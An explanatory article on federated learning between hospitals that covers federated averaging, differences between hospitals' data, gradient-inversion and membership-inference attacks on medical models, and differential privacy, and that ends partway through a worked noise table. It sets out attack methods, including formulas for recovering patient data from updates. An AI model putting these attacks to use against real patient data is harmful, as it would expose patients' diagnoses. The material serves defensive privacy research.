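# Privacy, accuracy and fairness between hospitals that train machine learning models together

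## How hospitals train a model together, and what they want from it

Federated learning is a way to train one machine learning model on several organisations' data without moving the data. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' records and sends a coordinating server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The server combines the changes and sends back the updated model. Researchers have tried the method for predicting deaths and complications from electronic records and for finding tumours or pneumonia in medical images.

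Hospitals that train a model together want to keep their patients' records private, to get a model that works well on their own wards, and to be treated fairly by partners that may be much larger. Whether one collaboration can achieve all three at once depends a good deal on how each aim is defined.

### Why the records stay where they are

Doctors owe their patients confidentiality, and data protection law adds to that duty. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital release identifiable records for research only under set conditions, such as the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids anyone to process health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research under safeguards. Neither law bans pooling records outright,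 but every transfer needs a legal basis and usually a contract. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform linking sites in Britain and Thailand, reports that laws or contracts often rule out centralising the data.

Removing names is not enough to protect patients' privacy. Rieke, Hancox and colleagues (2020) point out in *The future of digital health with federated learning* that a few remaining details can be enough to re-identify a patient, and software can rebuild a face from a CT or MRI scan of the head. A hospital also cannot realistically recall data once others have copies. *Ten Quick Tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (2026) lists more mundane obstacles to pooling data: the cost of central storage and computing, the number of agreements to negotiate, and the risk that a single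 breach exposes everything.

Yet a single hospital often has too few cases. The United States had over 2 million new cancer cases in 2025, according to *Ten Quick Tips*, but even California, the state with the most, had only a tenth of them. For a rare disease, there may be no single hospital with enough patients to train a useful model.

Veeranki, Hayn and colleagues (2026) measured the shortfall in Austria in *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms*. They used the records of 29,479 patients from eleven hospital networks, all belonging to one regional provider, to predict at admission who would develop delirium, an acute state of confusion. They scored each model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without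 it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Local-only models, each trained on a single hospital's data, scored from 0.633 to 0.829, and the small hospitals did worse than the large ones. A pooled model, trained on all the records in one place, scored 0.855.

A federated model is usually compared with local-only and pooled models. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* compares all three. For predicting death within a year, the local-only models had an AUROC of 0.747, the best federated method 0.758 and the best pooled model 0.762. A federated model can also do as well as a pooled one. For predicting death within three years, the federated method had an AUROC of 0.744 and the pooled model 0.743.

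Garcia-Dias and colleagues argue that the local-only model is the more important reference, because hospitals can seldom pool their data and a hospital that doesn't join would have to train a model alone. That seems right for a hospital deciding whether to join. The pooled model is still the better reference for measuring how much accuracy is lost through federation itself.

### One round of federated averaging

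The standard training method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced at Google for use on phones. Among hospitals, one round goes like this:

1. The server sends every hospital the current model, whose parameters are $w_t$.
2. Each hospital $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ patients. It works through the records in small batches, and after each batch it shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error. After one or more passes it has its own version, $w_{t+1}^k$.
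3. Each hospital sends the server its update, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. (It can also send the whole new version, which comes to the same thing, since the server already has $w_t$.)
4. The server averages the updates, weighting each hospital by its share of the patients, and adds the result to the model.

With $K$ hospitals and $n$ patients in all, the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

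Then the next round begins, and so on until the model is good enough.

Suppose hospital A has 10,000 patients, B has 1,000 and C has 100, so their weights are 90.1%, 9.0% and 0.9%. For some parameter, A's update is +0.10, B's is −0.20 and C's is +1.00. The weighted average is (1,000 − 200 + 100) / 11,100, or about +0.08. C's update is ten times the size of A's but adds a tenth as much to the total. With equal weights, the average would have been +0.30, and C would have dominated it.

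The size weights follow from what the method is trying to minimise, which is

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,F_k(w),$$

where $F_k(w)$ is the model's average error on the patients of hospital $k$. Written out, that is just the average error per patient across everybody, the same quantity that pooled training minimises. It counts patients and takes no notice of which hospital they belong to. Other weights are possible. Veeranki and colleagues, who averaged the predictions of finished local models instead of their parameters, got an AUROC of 0.794 with equal weights, 0.830 with weights by number of patients and 0.843 with weights by number of delirium cases.

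If each hospital takes exactly one step, using all its data, before the server averages, the result is identical to one step of training on the pooled records. Any difference from pooled training comes from letting the hospitals take many steps between averages. McMahan and colleagues used many steps to reduce communication, and needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with single steps. But Rieke and colleagues note that the more each site trains by itself, the weaker the guarantee that the whole procedure minimises the joint error. Hospitals have faster and steadier connections than phones, so they can average more often and recover some of the accuracy lost this way. However, each extra round gives anyone watching another set of updates to study.

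Every round begins with the server sending out a common model, because averaging the parameters of neural networks that started from different ones may not give a working network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small networks for reading handwritten digits, each trained on a different 600 examples. The average was useless when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full dataset than either network alone.

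### Few participants, each with many patients

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls training among organisations, such as hospitals, cross-silo, and training across phones and similar gadgets cross-device. Cross-silo training typically has between 2 and 100 participants, all known by name and nearly always available, so they can all join every round. Cross-device training can involve up to ten billion devices. Most of them take part in a given task only once, and 5% or more of those in a round may drop out before it ends.

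Almost all training between hospitals is cross-silo. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *From Challenges and Pitfalls to Recommendations and Opportunities*, reviewed 107 healthcare studies and classed 98 of them as cross-silo. Ten or fewer participants took part in 57 of the studies. Only 10 studies were real deployments and the other 97 were simulations, so much of the evidence on hospitals training together comes from researchers who divided up data they already had.

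Garcia-Dias and colleagues mention two working networks. One joins nine hospitals in Québec and covers more than a million patients. The other is installed at all 38 German university clinics, six of which have trained a model together. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) suggests that the obstacles for others are mostly organisational. Its 21 interviewees, from hospitals, banks, software firms and universities, talked about trust, privacy law and the difficulty of persuading partners to take part. Few mentioned communication overhead, a major focus of the research literature.

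For privacy, hospitals differ from phones mainly in how many people's data each one holds. A phone usually holds one person's data, so hiding the phone's contribution hides the person. A hospital holds thousands of people's records, and Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* that the protection should be for those people. The hospital's own participation may be public anyway, and in some places the law may require it to be. They also observe that a silo, such as a hospital, may have enough data to train a reasonable model alone. A hospital like A can therefore leave a collaboration that doesn't benefit it, which no phone can do and C probably can't either.

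### How hospitals differ

Differences between the hospitals' data are called heterogeneity. Researchers also call such data "non-IID", meaning not independent and identically distributed. We can model hospital $i$ as drawing each patient from its own probability distribution $P_i(x, y)$, where $x$ is the record or image and $y$ is the diagnosis. Hospitals can then differ in several separate ways besides size.

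Disease rates, $P_i(y)$, can differ widely between hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. If an X-ray shows a pattern that is ten times as common with pneumonia as without it, then by Bayes' rule the chance of pneumonia is about 84% at Mount Sinai but 11% at the NIH for the same pattern. If nothing else differs between the hospitals, a good model still ranks patients in the same order at both, and only the probabilities need adjusting.

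The distribution of patients, $P_i(x)$, can differ between hospitals. Chest X-rays from a children's hospital, for example, look very different from those taken at a general hospital. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, a pneumonia model trained on adults had an AUROC of 0.916 on children, while a model of the same design trained on children reached 0.975.

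A hospital's equipment affects how a given disease looks in its data, $P_i(x \mid y)$. At Mount Sinai, about four in five of the X-rays whose machine type was recorded came from portable machines. Zech and colleagues found that a neural network could identify the hospital system from the image alone for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Its cues included the labels that mark the left or right side of the body.

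Finally, two hospitals can attach different labels to the same patient, so that $P_i(y \mid x)$ differs. In that same X-ray collection, curators at Indiana University labelled by hand from the written reports, the NIH used software with handcrafted rules, and Mount Sinai's labels came from a statistical model trained on 405 hand-labelled reports. Delirium is harder to label because doctors often leave it out of the diagnostic codes. Veeranki and colleagues had to search discharge summaries for phrases such as "acute confusion" to find patients who had no delirium code.

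Avent and colleagues explain that a single shared model can in principle be right for every hospital if only the mix of patients varies between hospitals and the link from $x$ to $y$ is the same everywhere. If the same $x$ goes with different labels at different hospitals, each hospital may need its own version, because no single model can be right for all of them.

Differences between hospitals can also distort the AUROC. Zech and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, and it scored 0.931 on a mixture of the two. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one scores 0.861 on the mixture, because roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia cases were at Mount Sinai and four in five of the X-rays without pneumonia were at the NIH. A model that has mainly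 learned to tell hospitals apart can therefore score well on everyone's patients combined, and the only safe course is to measure the AUROC at each hospital separately. But if one patient in ten has the condition, a hospital like C has only ten cases, and any AUROC it computes is very uncertain.

### What the hospitals want, and who might get in the way

For privacy, hospitals want to prevent anyone who handles the updates or the finished model from learning anything about a patient that depends on her record being in the training data. For accuracy, they want the model to predict well at each individual hospital, and at minimum no worse than a model that hospital could have trained alone. They also want the model to be fair to every hospital, which some take to mean equal accuracy for all and others a benefit in proportion to what each contributed.

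Federated learning does not ensure privacy by itself. Patient records stay at each hospital, but the updates it sends out are computed from those records and can reveal some of their content. Avent and colleagues state that the basic method has no formal privacy guarantee. How much additional protection a hospital needs depends on whom it wants to protect the records from.

The coordinating server is in the strongest position to learn about the hospitals' data, because in the basic method it receives each hospital's update separately in every round. Its operator may be "honest but curious", following the rules but studying the updates, or malicious, tampering with the training to extract more information.

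Another hospital sees less, but it can still learn about A's update. B receives the shared model before and after each round and knows its own update, so it can subtract its own part and recover the combined update of A and C. A's update makes up 99% of that by weight. If only A and B were training together, B could work out A's update exactly.

Another concern is anyone who obtains the finished model, whether an outside company, a thief or a member of the public with access to its predictions. These people see none of the training rounds. Avent and colleagues think outsiders are a lesser concern than other participants in cross-silo training, because often only the participants receive the model.

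Contracts can provide some of the protection hospitals need. Rieke and colleagues distinguish trusted federations, whose members have signed an enforceable agreement and can drop some of the heavier technical defences, from larger ones where such an agreement is impractical. A contract lets a hospital sue a partner that misuses what it receives, but it doesn't protect against a break-in at the partner's end or help once a model has left the group.

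## What shared updates and finished models reveal about patients

Information about patients can leak from a federation through the updates that hospitals send during training and through the finished model. Someone who holds a hospital's updates can try to rebuild the records used to compute them, such as a patient's chest X-ray. Someone who has only the finished model usually tries a more modest attack called membership inference, which means working out whether the training data included a particular person's record.

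### Why an update carries information about records

Each training step uses the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error on the current batch changes as each parameter changes. The gradient depends on the records in the batch, and for a very simple model, anyone who sees the gradient can reconstruct a record from it.

Take a model that predicts a patient's risk $p$ from the entries $x_1, x_2, \dots$ in her record, using one weight $w_j$ for each entry and a constant $b$ (this is logistic regression). If $y$ is 1 when she develops the condition and 0 when she doesn't, the gradient of the usual error measure $L$ is

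$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = (p-y)\,x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = p-y .$$

Dividing the gradient for $w_j$ by the gradient for $b$ gives $x_j$ exactly. Suppose she is 70, the model predicts a risk of 0.2, and she develops the condition. The gradient is −0.8 for the constant and −56 for the weight on age, so −56 / −0.8 = 70 gives her age. The server can recover every other entry in her record the same way.

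Averaging over several patients prevents this. If the batch also contains a 40-year-old with a predicted risk of 0.3 who stays well, the averages become −0.25 and −22. Their ratio is 88, which is neither patient's age.

A deep network doesn't allow such a simple division, so attackers search for the image instead, a method known as gradient inversion. The server knows the parameters $w$, because it sent them out, and it has the hospital's gradient $g$. It starts from a guessed image, computes the gradient that this image would have produced, and keeps adjusting the image to bring the two gradients closer together. In symbols, it looks for

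$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; d\big(\nabla_w L(w; x, y),\, g\big),$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two gradients are. The diagnosis $y$ is rarely an obstacle. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, note that an attacker can usually infer the labels as long as no two images in the batch share one. The harder problem is that many different images can produce nearly the same gradient. Attackers therefore favour smooth images or start from a typical one, and the result may then owe more to the starting image than to the patient's.

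### When reconstruction works on medical images

The fullest test on medical images is reported in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the chip company Nvidia. They simulated nine hospitals training a ResNet-18, a common image network, to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Eight hospitals had between 8 and 512 training images each and processed them in batches of four or eight, while the ninth had only one image. The researchers then took the role of the server and tried to reconstruct images from each hospital's updates.

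Only the hospital with one image leaked a patient's X-ray. The attack started from an average chest X-ray, so a reconstruction counted as a leak only if it resembled the patient's X-ray more closely than that average did. Reconstructions from the other hospitals sometimes looked like real chest X-rays but matched none of the training images. Tests on retinal photographs showed the same pattern. In general, larger batches and more local steps weakened the attack, so hospital C, with 100 patients, is more exposed than hospital A, with 10,000, but much less exposed than the hospital with one image.

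Reconstruction is hard when hospitals average their models after every step if each hospital uses all its data in that step, as it must to match pooled training exactly, because the batch is then as large as it can be. Averaging this often also leaves the attacker fewer local steps to account for, which might otherwise make reconstruction easier.

How large a batch needs to be is less clear. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) concludes that batches smaller than 32 are unsafe against the strongest attack, even with some weak defences. Yet one hospital in the Nvidia simulation took a single step on one batch of eight images and did not leak, so X-rays may not need batches as large as 32.

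Another factor is batch normalisation. Many image networks contain layers that rescale the network's internal values using the mean and variance of the current batch. These layers also keep running averages of both, which a hospital normally sends along with its update. With the usual settings, each step moves the running mean a tenth of the way towards the batch mean:

$$m_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,m_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,m_{\text{batch}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{\text{batch}} = 10\,m_{\text{new}} - 9\,m_{\text{old}} .$$

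The server knows $m_{\text{old}}$ because it sent it out, so after a single step it can compute the exact mean of the hospital's batch. Valadi and colleagues used this calculation to get better reconstructions than earlier attacks. After many steps the estimate becomes unreliable, which is one reason hospitals that train for longer between rounds are harder to attack. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues withheld these statistics from the server, the attack failed even on the hospital with one image. But each hospital then keeps its own normalisation values, so the federation ends up with several versions of the model instead of one.

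Evidence conflicts on whether updates from early or late in training reveal more about patients, so hospitals can't count on any stage being safe. Hatamizadeh and colleagues reconstructed sharper images from round 90 of 100 than from early rounds, perhaps because the network had by then learned more about what X-rays look like. They also found that recognisable reconstructions were more likely when training started from a pretrained network, as most developers do, than when it started from scratch. But *Enabling End-to-End Secure Federated Learning in Biomedical Research on Heterogeneous Computing Environments* (2023) cites earlier work in which more training made the attack less effective.

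Newer tests suggest that reconstruction is harder than the early demonstrations implied. Valadi and colleagues attacked five modern networks on ordinary photographs, under conditions that favoured the attacker: one image per batch, one step, and known labels. They recovered a partly recognisable picture only from Swin-T, and adding a second image to the batch reduced it to noise. Small design details still mattered a great deal. A ResNet-18 that normalises before each filtering step leaked, while one of the same size that normalises afterwards resisted the attack. The researchers warn that common medical setups, with small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the designs that leaked. They also tested only one image per setting and did not test attackers who have an image generator trained on similar data.

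Most of this work concerns images, but many hospitals train on tables of codes and measurements. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy regulator concluded that the local models' weights might contain sensitive information that a gradient inversion attack could expose, and the project was not extended. The pilot's models used tables, so results on photographs can't show whether the regulator was too cautious.

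A malicious server is more dangerous than one that only observes the updates it receives. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* assumes a server that can alter the model's architecture to extract text, and defends this as a fair worst case for international federations, where oversight may be uneven. Sending smaller updates doesn't necessarily prevent leaks. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) reconstructed ordinary photographs from the updates of participants who trained only a small set of parameters added to the model.

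Even where reconstruction fails, an update may reveal that a patient's data was used in training. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* includes an attack in which the server uses each centre's gradients to judge whether a given pair of scans was in that centre's training set. Most research on membership inference, however, examines attacks on the finished model.

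### How membership inference works

Learning that someone's record was in a training set may reveal a diagnosis. Ben Glocker, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, explains in an article by Ruth Ntumba that membership reveals little when the training data cover a broad population, but a lot when they cover only patients with a particular disease. *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), an article from the Technical University of Munich, gives the example of a model that predicts from blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A blood test alone doesn't show that someone has cancer, but if an attacker can show that the test was in that model's training data, the patient probably has or had it. An insurer who found out could raise the patient's premiums.

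According to TUM, the attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the person's record, and the means to run other models trained on the same type of data. A partner hospital already has the model and plenty of similar data. It may also have the record, if the patient brought her scans from the other hospital.

The attack works because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. High confidence alone is weak evidence that a record was in the training data, because some cases are easy for any model. The attacker therefore needs to know how confident a model would be about that particular record with and without training on it.

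Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, show how to measure this. They trained 200 models, each on a random half of the same group of patients, so that every patient was in the training data of exactly 100 models. For each record they computed a score $s$ from every model, namely the log-odds that the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over the possible diagnoses. The 100 models trained with the record give scores with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$, and the 100 trained without it give $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$. Treating both sets of scores as bell curves, the attacker takes the target model's score on the record and computes the likelihood ratio

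$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})},$$

which says how many times likelier that score is if the record was in the training data than if it wasn't. How exposed the record is overall depends on how far apart the two curves lie:

$$\theta = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{in}}+\sigma^2_{\text{out}}}}\right),$$

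where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This $\theta$ is the record's attack AUC, the chance that a random model trained with the record scores it higher than a random model trained without it. The scale is the same as for a diagnostic model's AUROC.

Suppose an ordinary patient's record scores 2 on average from models trained with it and 1 from models trained without it. For an unusual patient, the averages are 3 and −1, and all the scores have a standard deviation of 1. The attack's AUC is then 0.76 for the ordinary patient and 0.998 for the unusual one. If the target model gives the ordinary patient a score of 1.8, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.35. If it gives the unusual patient 2.8, the ratio is over 1,300.

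### Low average risk, near-certainty for some patients

Earlier tests on medical models were fairly reassuring. *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* reports an attack AUC of 0.71 against a classifier of oncologists' notes, but the classifier was overfit, meaning it matched its training data too closely to do as well on new cases. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) attacked a large model of hospital records using 10,000 samples. The model's scores were slightly higher for patients in the training data, but the difference was not statistically significant.

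Tonekaboni and colleagues also point out that a correct prediction about a patient is not necessarily a leak. Their model predicted HIV for a patient whose laboratory results included a very low count of CD8 cells, a kind of immune cell. A doctor might suspect HIV from the same results, whether or not the patient's record was in the training data. They were more concerned when the model predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose prompt mentioned little beyond falls and a short emergency visit. To separate memorised facts from general patterns, they suggest changing identifying details such as age and checking whether the prediction stays the same. In two of the cases they show, it did for similar ages, which suggests a general pattern.

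However, an average can hide a serious risk to a few patients. If an attack identifies one patient in a hundred perfectly and does no better than guessing on the rest, its average AUC is 0.505. In *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) attacked models trained on seven medical datasets and found this kind of uneven risk. The datasets included images, electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and electronic health records. One contained 21,799 electrocardiograms and another 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

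Knolle and colleagues used a likelihood-ratio test to infer whether each record had been in the training data, then worked out the risk for each patient, who may have contributed several similar records. The attack was nearly perfect for some patients even when its overall result was close to random guessing. This can happen because most patients resemble many others, so leaving one patient out of training hardly changes the model's score on her record. The score can change a lot if the patient has few counterparts in the data.

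Knolle and colleagues found that privacy attacks succeeded disproportionately often against under-represented groups, which they defined by disease status, self-reported race, insurance, sex or imaging protocol. Nature Asia's *Privacy risks from medical AI models* (2026) lists people with rare diseases and people of the less common sex in a dataset among these groups, so men may be more exposed in one dataset and women in another. Askari and Golnari add that group size partly explains why some groups appeared so often among the most exposed patients.

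The finding on imaging protocols is especially relevant to hospitals that train together, because a small hospital with an unusual scanner may supply the only images of their kind. Its patients could then stand out in the shared model even if nothing about them is medically rare. But a patient with a rare disease may be the only case at her own hospital and one of thirty in the federation, which should make her harder to single out. None of these studies measured either effect in a federation.

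The number of patients facing highly successful attacks rose substantially with model capacity, roughly the amount of detail a model can fit. The researchers told TUM that the problem could therefore grow as medical models improve. They recommend checking the risk to individual patients before releasing a model, restricting access to it, and training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model.

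### Leakage that buys no accuracy

If larger models are more accurate but also reveal more about patients, hospitals might have to give up accuracy to protect their patients. However, the chest X-ray study by Askari and Golnari suggests that some of this leakage comes with no gain in accuracy.

They started from existing image networks called encoders, which turn each X-ray into a list of several hundred numbers. They left the encoders unchanged and trained only a small head that turns those numbers into diagnoses. The simplest heads were linear, computing a weighted sum of the numbers. The others had a hidden layer of 8, 64 or 512 units, which let them learn more complicated rules. The table shows one run with RAD-DINO, an encoder built for radiology, on the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

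| Head | Diagnostic AUROC | Attack AUC | Patients with an attack AUC of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 30 epochs | 0.779 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| 8 units, 30 epochs | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0.0% |
| 64 units, 30 epochs | 0.765 | 0.689 | 1.0% |
| 512 units, 5 epochs | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| 512 units, 30 epochs | 0.770 | 0.907 | 59.3% |

Replacing the largest head with a linear one cut the attack AUC from 0.907 to 0.694 without reducing diagnostic accuracy. Stopping the largest head's training after 5 epochs worked about as well. A hospital that chose between these heads on accuracy alone would have had no reason to avoid the one most vulnerable to the attack.

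Leakage can be reduced without losing accuracy only up to a point, though. Shrinking the hidden layer to 8 units brought the attack close to guessing but lowered the diagnostic AUROC by more than 0.1. With the linear head, the attack still had an AUC of at least 0.9 for 1.4% of the 10,500 patients in the audit, or about 150 people. An apparent trade-off between privacy and accuracy can therefore be partly a result of careless training, and the real trade-off begins only after hospitals have removed the leakage that does nothing for accuracy.

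That point depends on the data and the encoder. Shorter training or a linear head lowered diagnostic AUROC by about 0.02 with another encoder, BiomedCLIP, on X-rays from the NIH. RAD-DINO's original training data included CheXpert, so its results on CheXpert may not be typical. Askari and Golnari kept the encoders fixed, so hospitals that retrain a whole network together may see a different pattern.

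They then asked whether patients leak because the encoder's numbers carry their age, sex and race. These traits were easy to read off: for sex, a simple classifier working on RAD-DINO's numbers had an AUROC of 1.00. But on CheXpert, how clearly a patient's traits showed up had almost no relation to how exposed she was, in any of 72 comparisons. Erasing the demographic information that a linear classifier could read left leakage unchanged, with an attack AUC of 0.907 before and 0.913 after for the large head on RAD-DINO. (The erasure was incomplete, since a more complex classifier could still recover sex.)

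Erasing demographic information did improve fairness between patient groups. With BiomedCLIP, the model wrongly called sick patients healthy at different rates for patients under 40 and for the largest age group, and erasure reduced that gap from 0.167 to 0.054. But making a model fairer this way does not necessarily make patients safer.

This is compatible with Knolle and colleagues' finding that minority groups were more exposed, because Askari and Golnari measured how clearly the encoder represents a trait after allowing for the size of the patient's group, and an encoder can represent a common trait clearly. In their tests, the more exposed patients tended to have many findings on their X-rays, rare findings, or few similar patients in the data. Even these features left at least 70% of the variation between patients unexplained once the researchers corrected for some patients having more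 X-rays than others. A hospital therefore can't reliably identify its vulnerable patients from their characteristics and would have to run the attack to find them.

### How serious the threat is

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference is rarely a real threat. Their review appeared in March 2026, three months before the audit by Knolle and colleagues. They set five conditions that an attack must meet:

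- The training data must allow membership to reveal something sensitive about a person beyond doubt.
- The target model must not be overfit, with accuracy on training data at most 10 percentage points above its accuracy on new data.
- The model must be good enough to use, with accuracy within 5% of the best available.
- At least 95% of the people whom the attack flags must really be members, assuming that one candidate in ten is.
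- The attack must not need unreasonable computing power.

The paper examined 61 combinations of an attack and a dataset, most of them outside medicine. Sixteen met the reliability condition. Of the 37 with enough information to judge overfitting, only 10 used a model that wasn't overfit. No combination met all the technical conditions. The paper concludes that hospitals and others may be sacrificing accuracy to defend against a weak threat, and that even a 1% loss of accuracy can matter when diagnosing rare diseases.

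Their point about reliability is sound. If a fraction $p$ of candidates are members, the share of flagged people who really are members is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p)\times \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR is the share of members whom the attack flags and FPR the share of non-members whom it flags by mistake. In the chest X-ray study, the attack on the leakiest head flagged 12.4% of members when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members. With one member in ten candidates, that gives a precision of 93%, just short of the threshold. The linear head gives 76%. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, precision against the leakiest head falls to 56%.

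These figures assume that the attacker treats all patients alike, but he can use his reference models to find the patients whose scores change most when their records are in the training data. Take the unusual patient described earlier, whose scores average 3 with her record and −1 without it. If the attacker calls her a member only when the target model's score exceeds 2, he correctly identifies her 84% of the time when she is a member and wrongly calls her one 0.13% of the time when she isn't. At the same one-in-ten odds, the precision is about 99%. For the ordinary patient, a cut-off with the same false-positive rate gives a precision of 65%. An attack that fails the reliability test across a dataset can therefore still pass it easily for a few people in it.

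Jebreel and colleagues also object that attacks often flag different people when the target model changes slightly. This objection applies less to the most exposed patients. In the chest X-ray study, a patient could reach an attack AUC near 1 only if the attack worked on her across nearly all of the 200 models, each trained on a different half of the patients.

The computing an attack needs seems to be less of an obstacle for medical models than for the large networks in the review. More developers now build medical models by training a small head on a fixed encoder, and training 200 such heads takes far less computing than training 200 full networks. Finding suitable reference data may be harder. Askari and Golnari trained their reference models on the same pool of patients as the targets, which favours the attacker. Jebreel and colleagues cite evidence that false alarms increase when the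 reference data differ from the target's. A partner hospital with different scanners and patients would face that problem too.

The condition on what membership reveals is the hardest to apply. Jebreel and colleagues argue that unless the training data cover a whole population, the target can plausibly say that the matching record belongs to someone else. This is persuasive for a table with a few common entries, such as age and sex, but much less so for an X-ray or a full panel of blood results, which few other people could match exactly. Jebreel and colleagues also accept that membership alone can be sensitive when everyone in the dataset has the same medical condition, as in the immunotherapy example.

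The danger to a patient therefore depends on whose data the hospitals train on as well as on the attack. A successful attack on a delirium model trained on everyone admitted reveals that a person was once in hospital, while an equally successful attack on a model trained on cancer patients' blood tests reveals that the person had cancer.

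## How differential privacy works between hospitals, and whom it protects

Differential privacy uses random noise to limit how much any one record can change the trained model. Larger batches or shorter training may also reduce leakage, but only differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee covers every record, including those of unusual patients whom a hospital would otherwise have to find by attacking its own model.

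### The definition

Let $M$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it, so that two runs on the same data can produce different models. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record, and for any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta .$$

Suppose a hospital trains a model twice, once with a patient's record and once with somebody else's in its place. For any result an attacker hopes to see, the probability with her record is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability with the replacement, plus a small extra probability $\delta$. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 1.1 for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, 2.7 for an $\varepsilon$ of 1, and nearly 3,000 for an $\varepsilon$ of 8. $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are called the privacy budget, and smaller values mean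 stronger protection.

The usual advice is to keep $\delta$ no larger than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records, according to *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies. A much smaller $\delta$ is safer, because a hospital that picked one patient at random and published her whole record would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$.

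The guarantee holds whatever people later do with the result and whatever else they know. Outsiders can query a finished model as often as they like without weakening the guarantee, but each new use of the records uses up more of the budget. If a hospital releases two results from the same data, with budgets $(\varepsilon_1,\delta_1)$ and $(\varepsilon_2,\delta_2)$, their combined budget is $(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2,\ \delta_1+\delta_2)$.

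A model trained with differential privacy can still learn general medical facts, such as which blood results often go with a disease. Anyone can apply those facts to a patient, whether or not her records were in the training data.

### The same guarantee at three hospitals

The simplest thing to protect is a single number. Suppose hospitals A, B and C, with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 patients, each want to publish the share of their patients who have some disease, and the share is 10% at all three. Swapping one patient for another changes it by at most $1/n$. To hide a change of that size, a hospital can add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation

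$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

a formula that holds for $\varepsilon$ below 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, it comes to about $9.7/n$.

We can compare this with the ordinary sampling error, which is how much the rate would vary anyway because of chance in who fell ill. For a rate of 10%, that is $\sqrt{0.1\times 0.9/n}$, or $0.3/\sqrt{n}$.

| Hospital | Patients | Privacy noise (percentage points) | Sampling error (percentage points) | Noise ÷ sampling error |
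|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| C | 100 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

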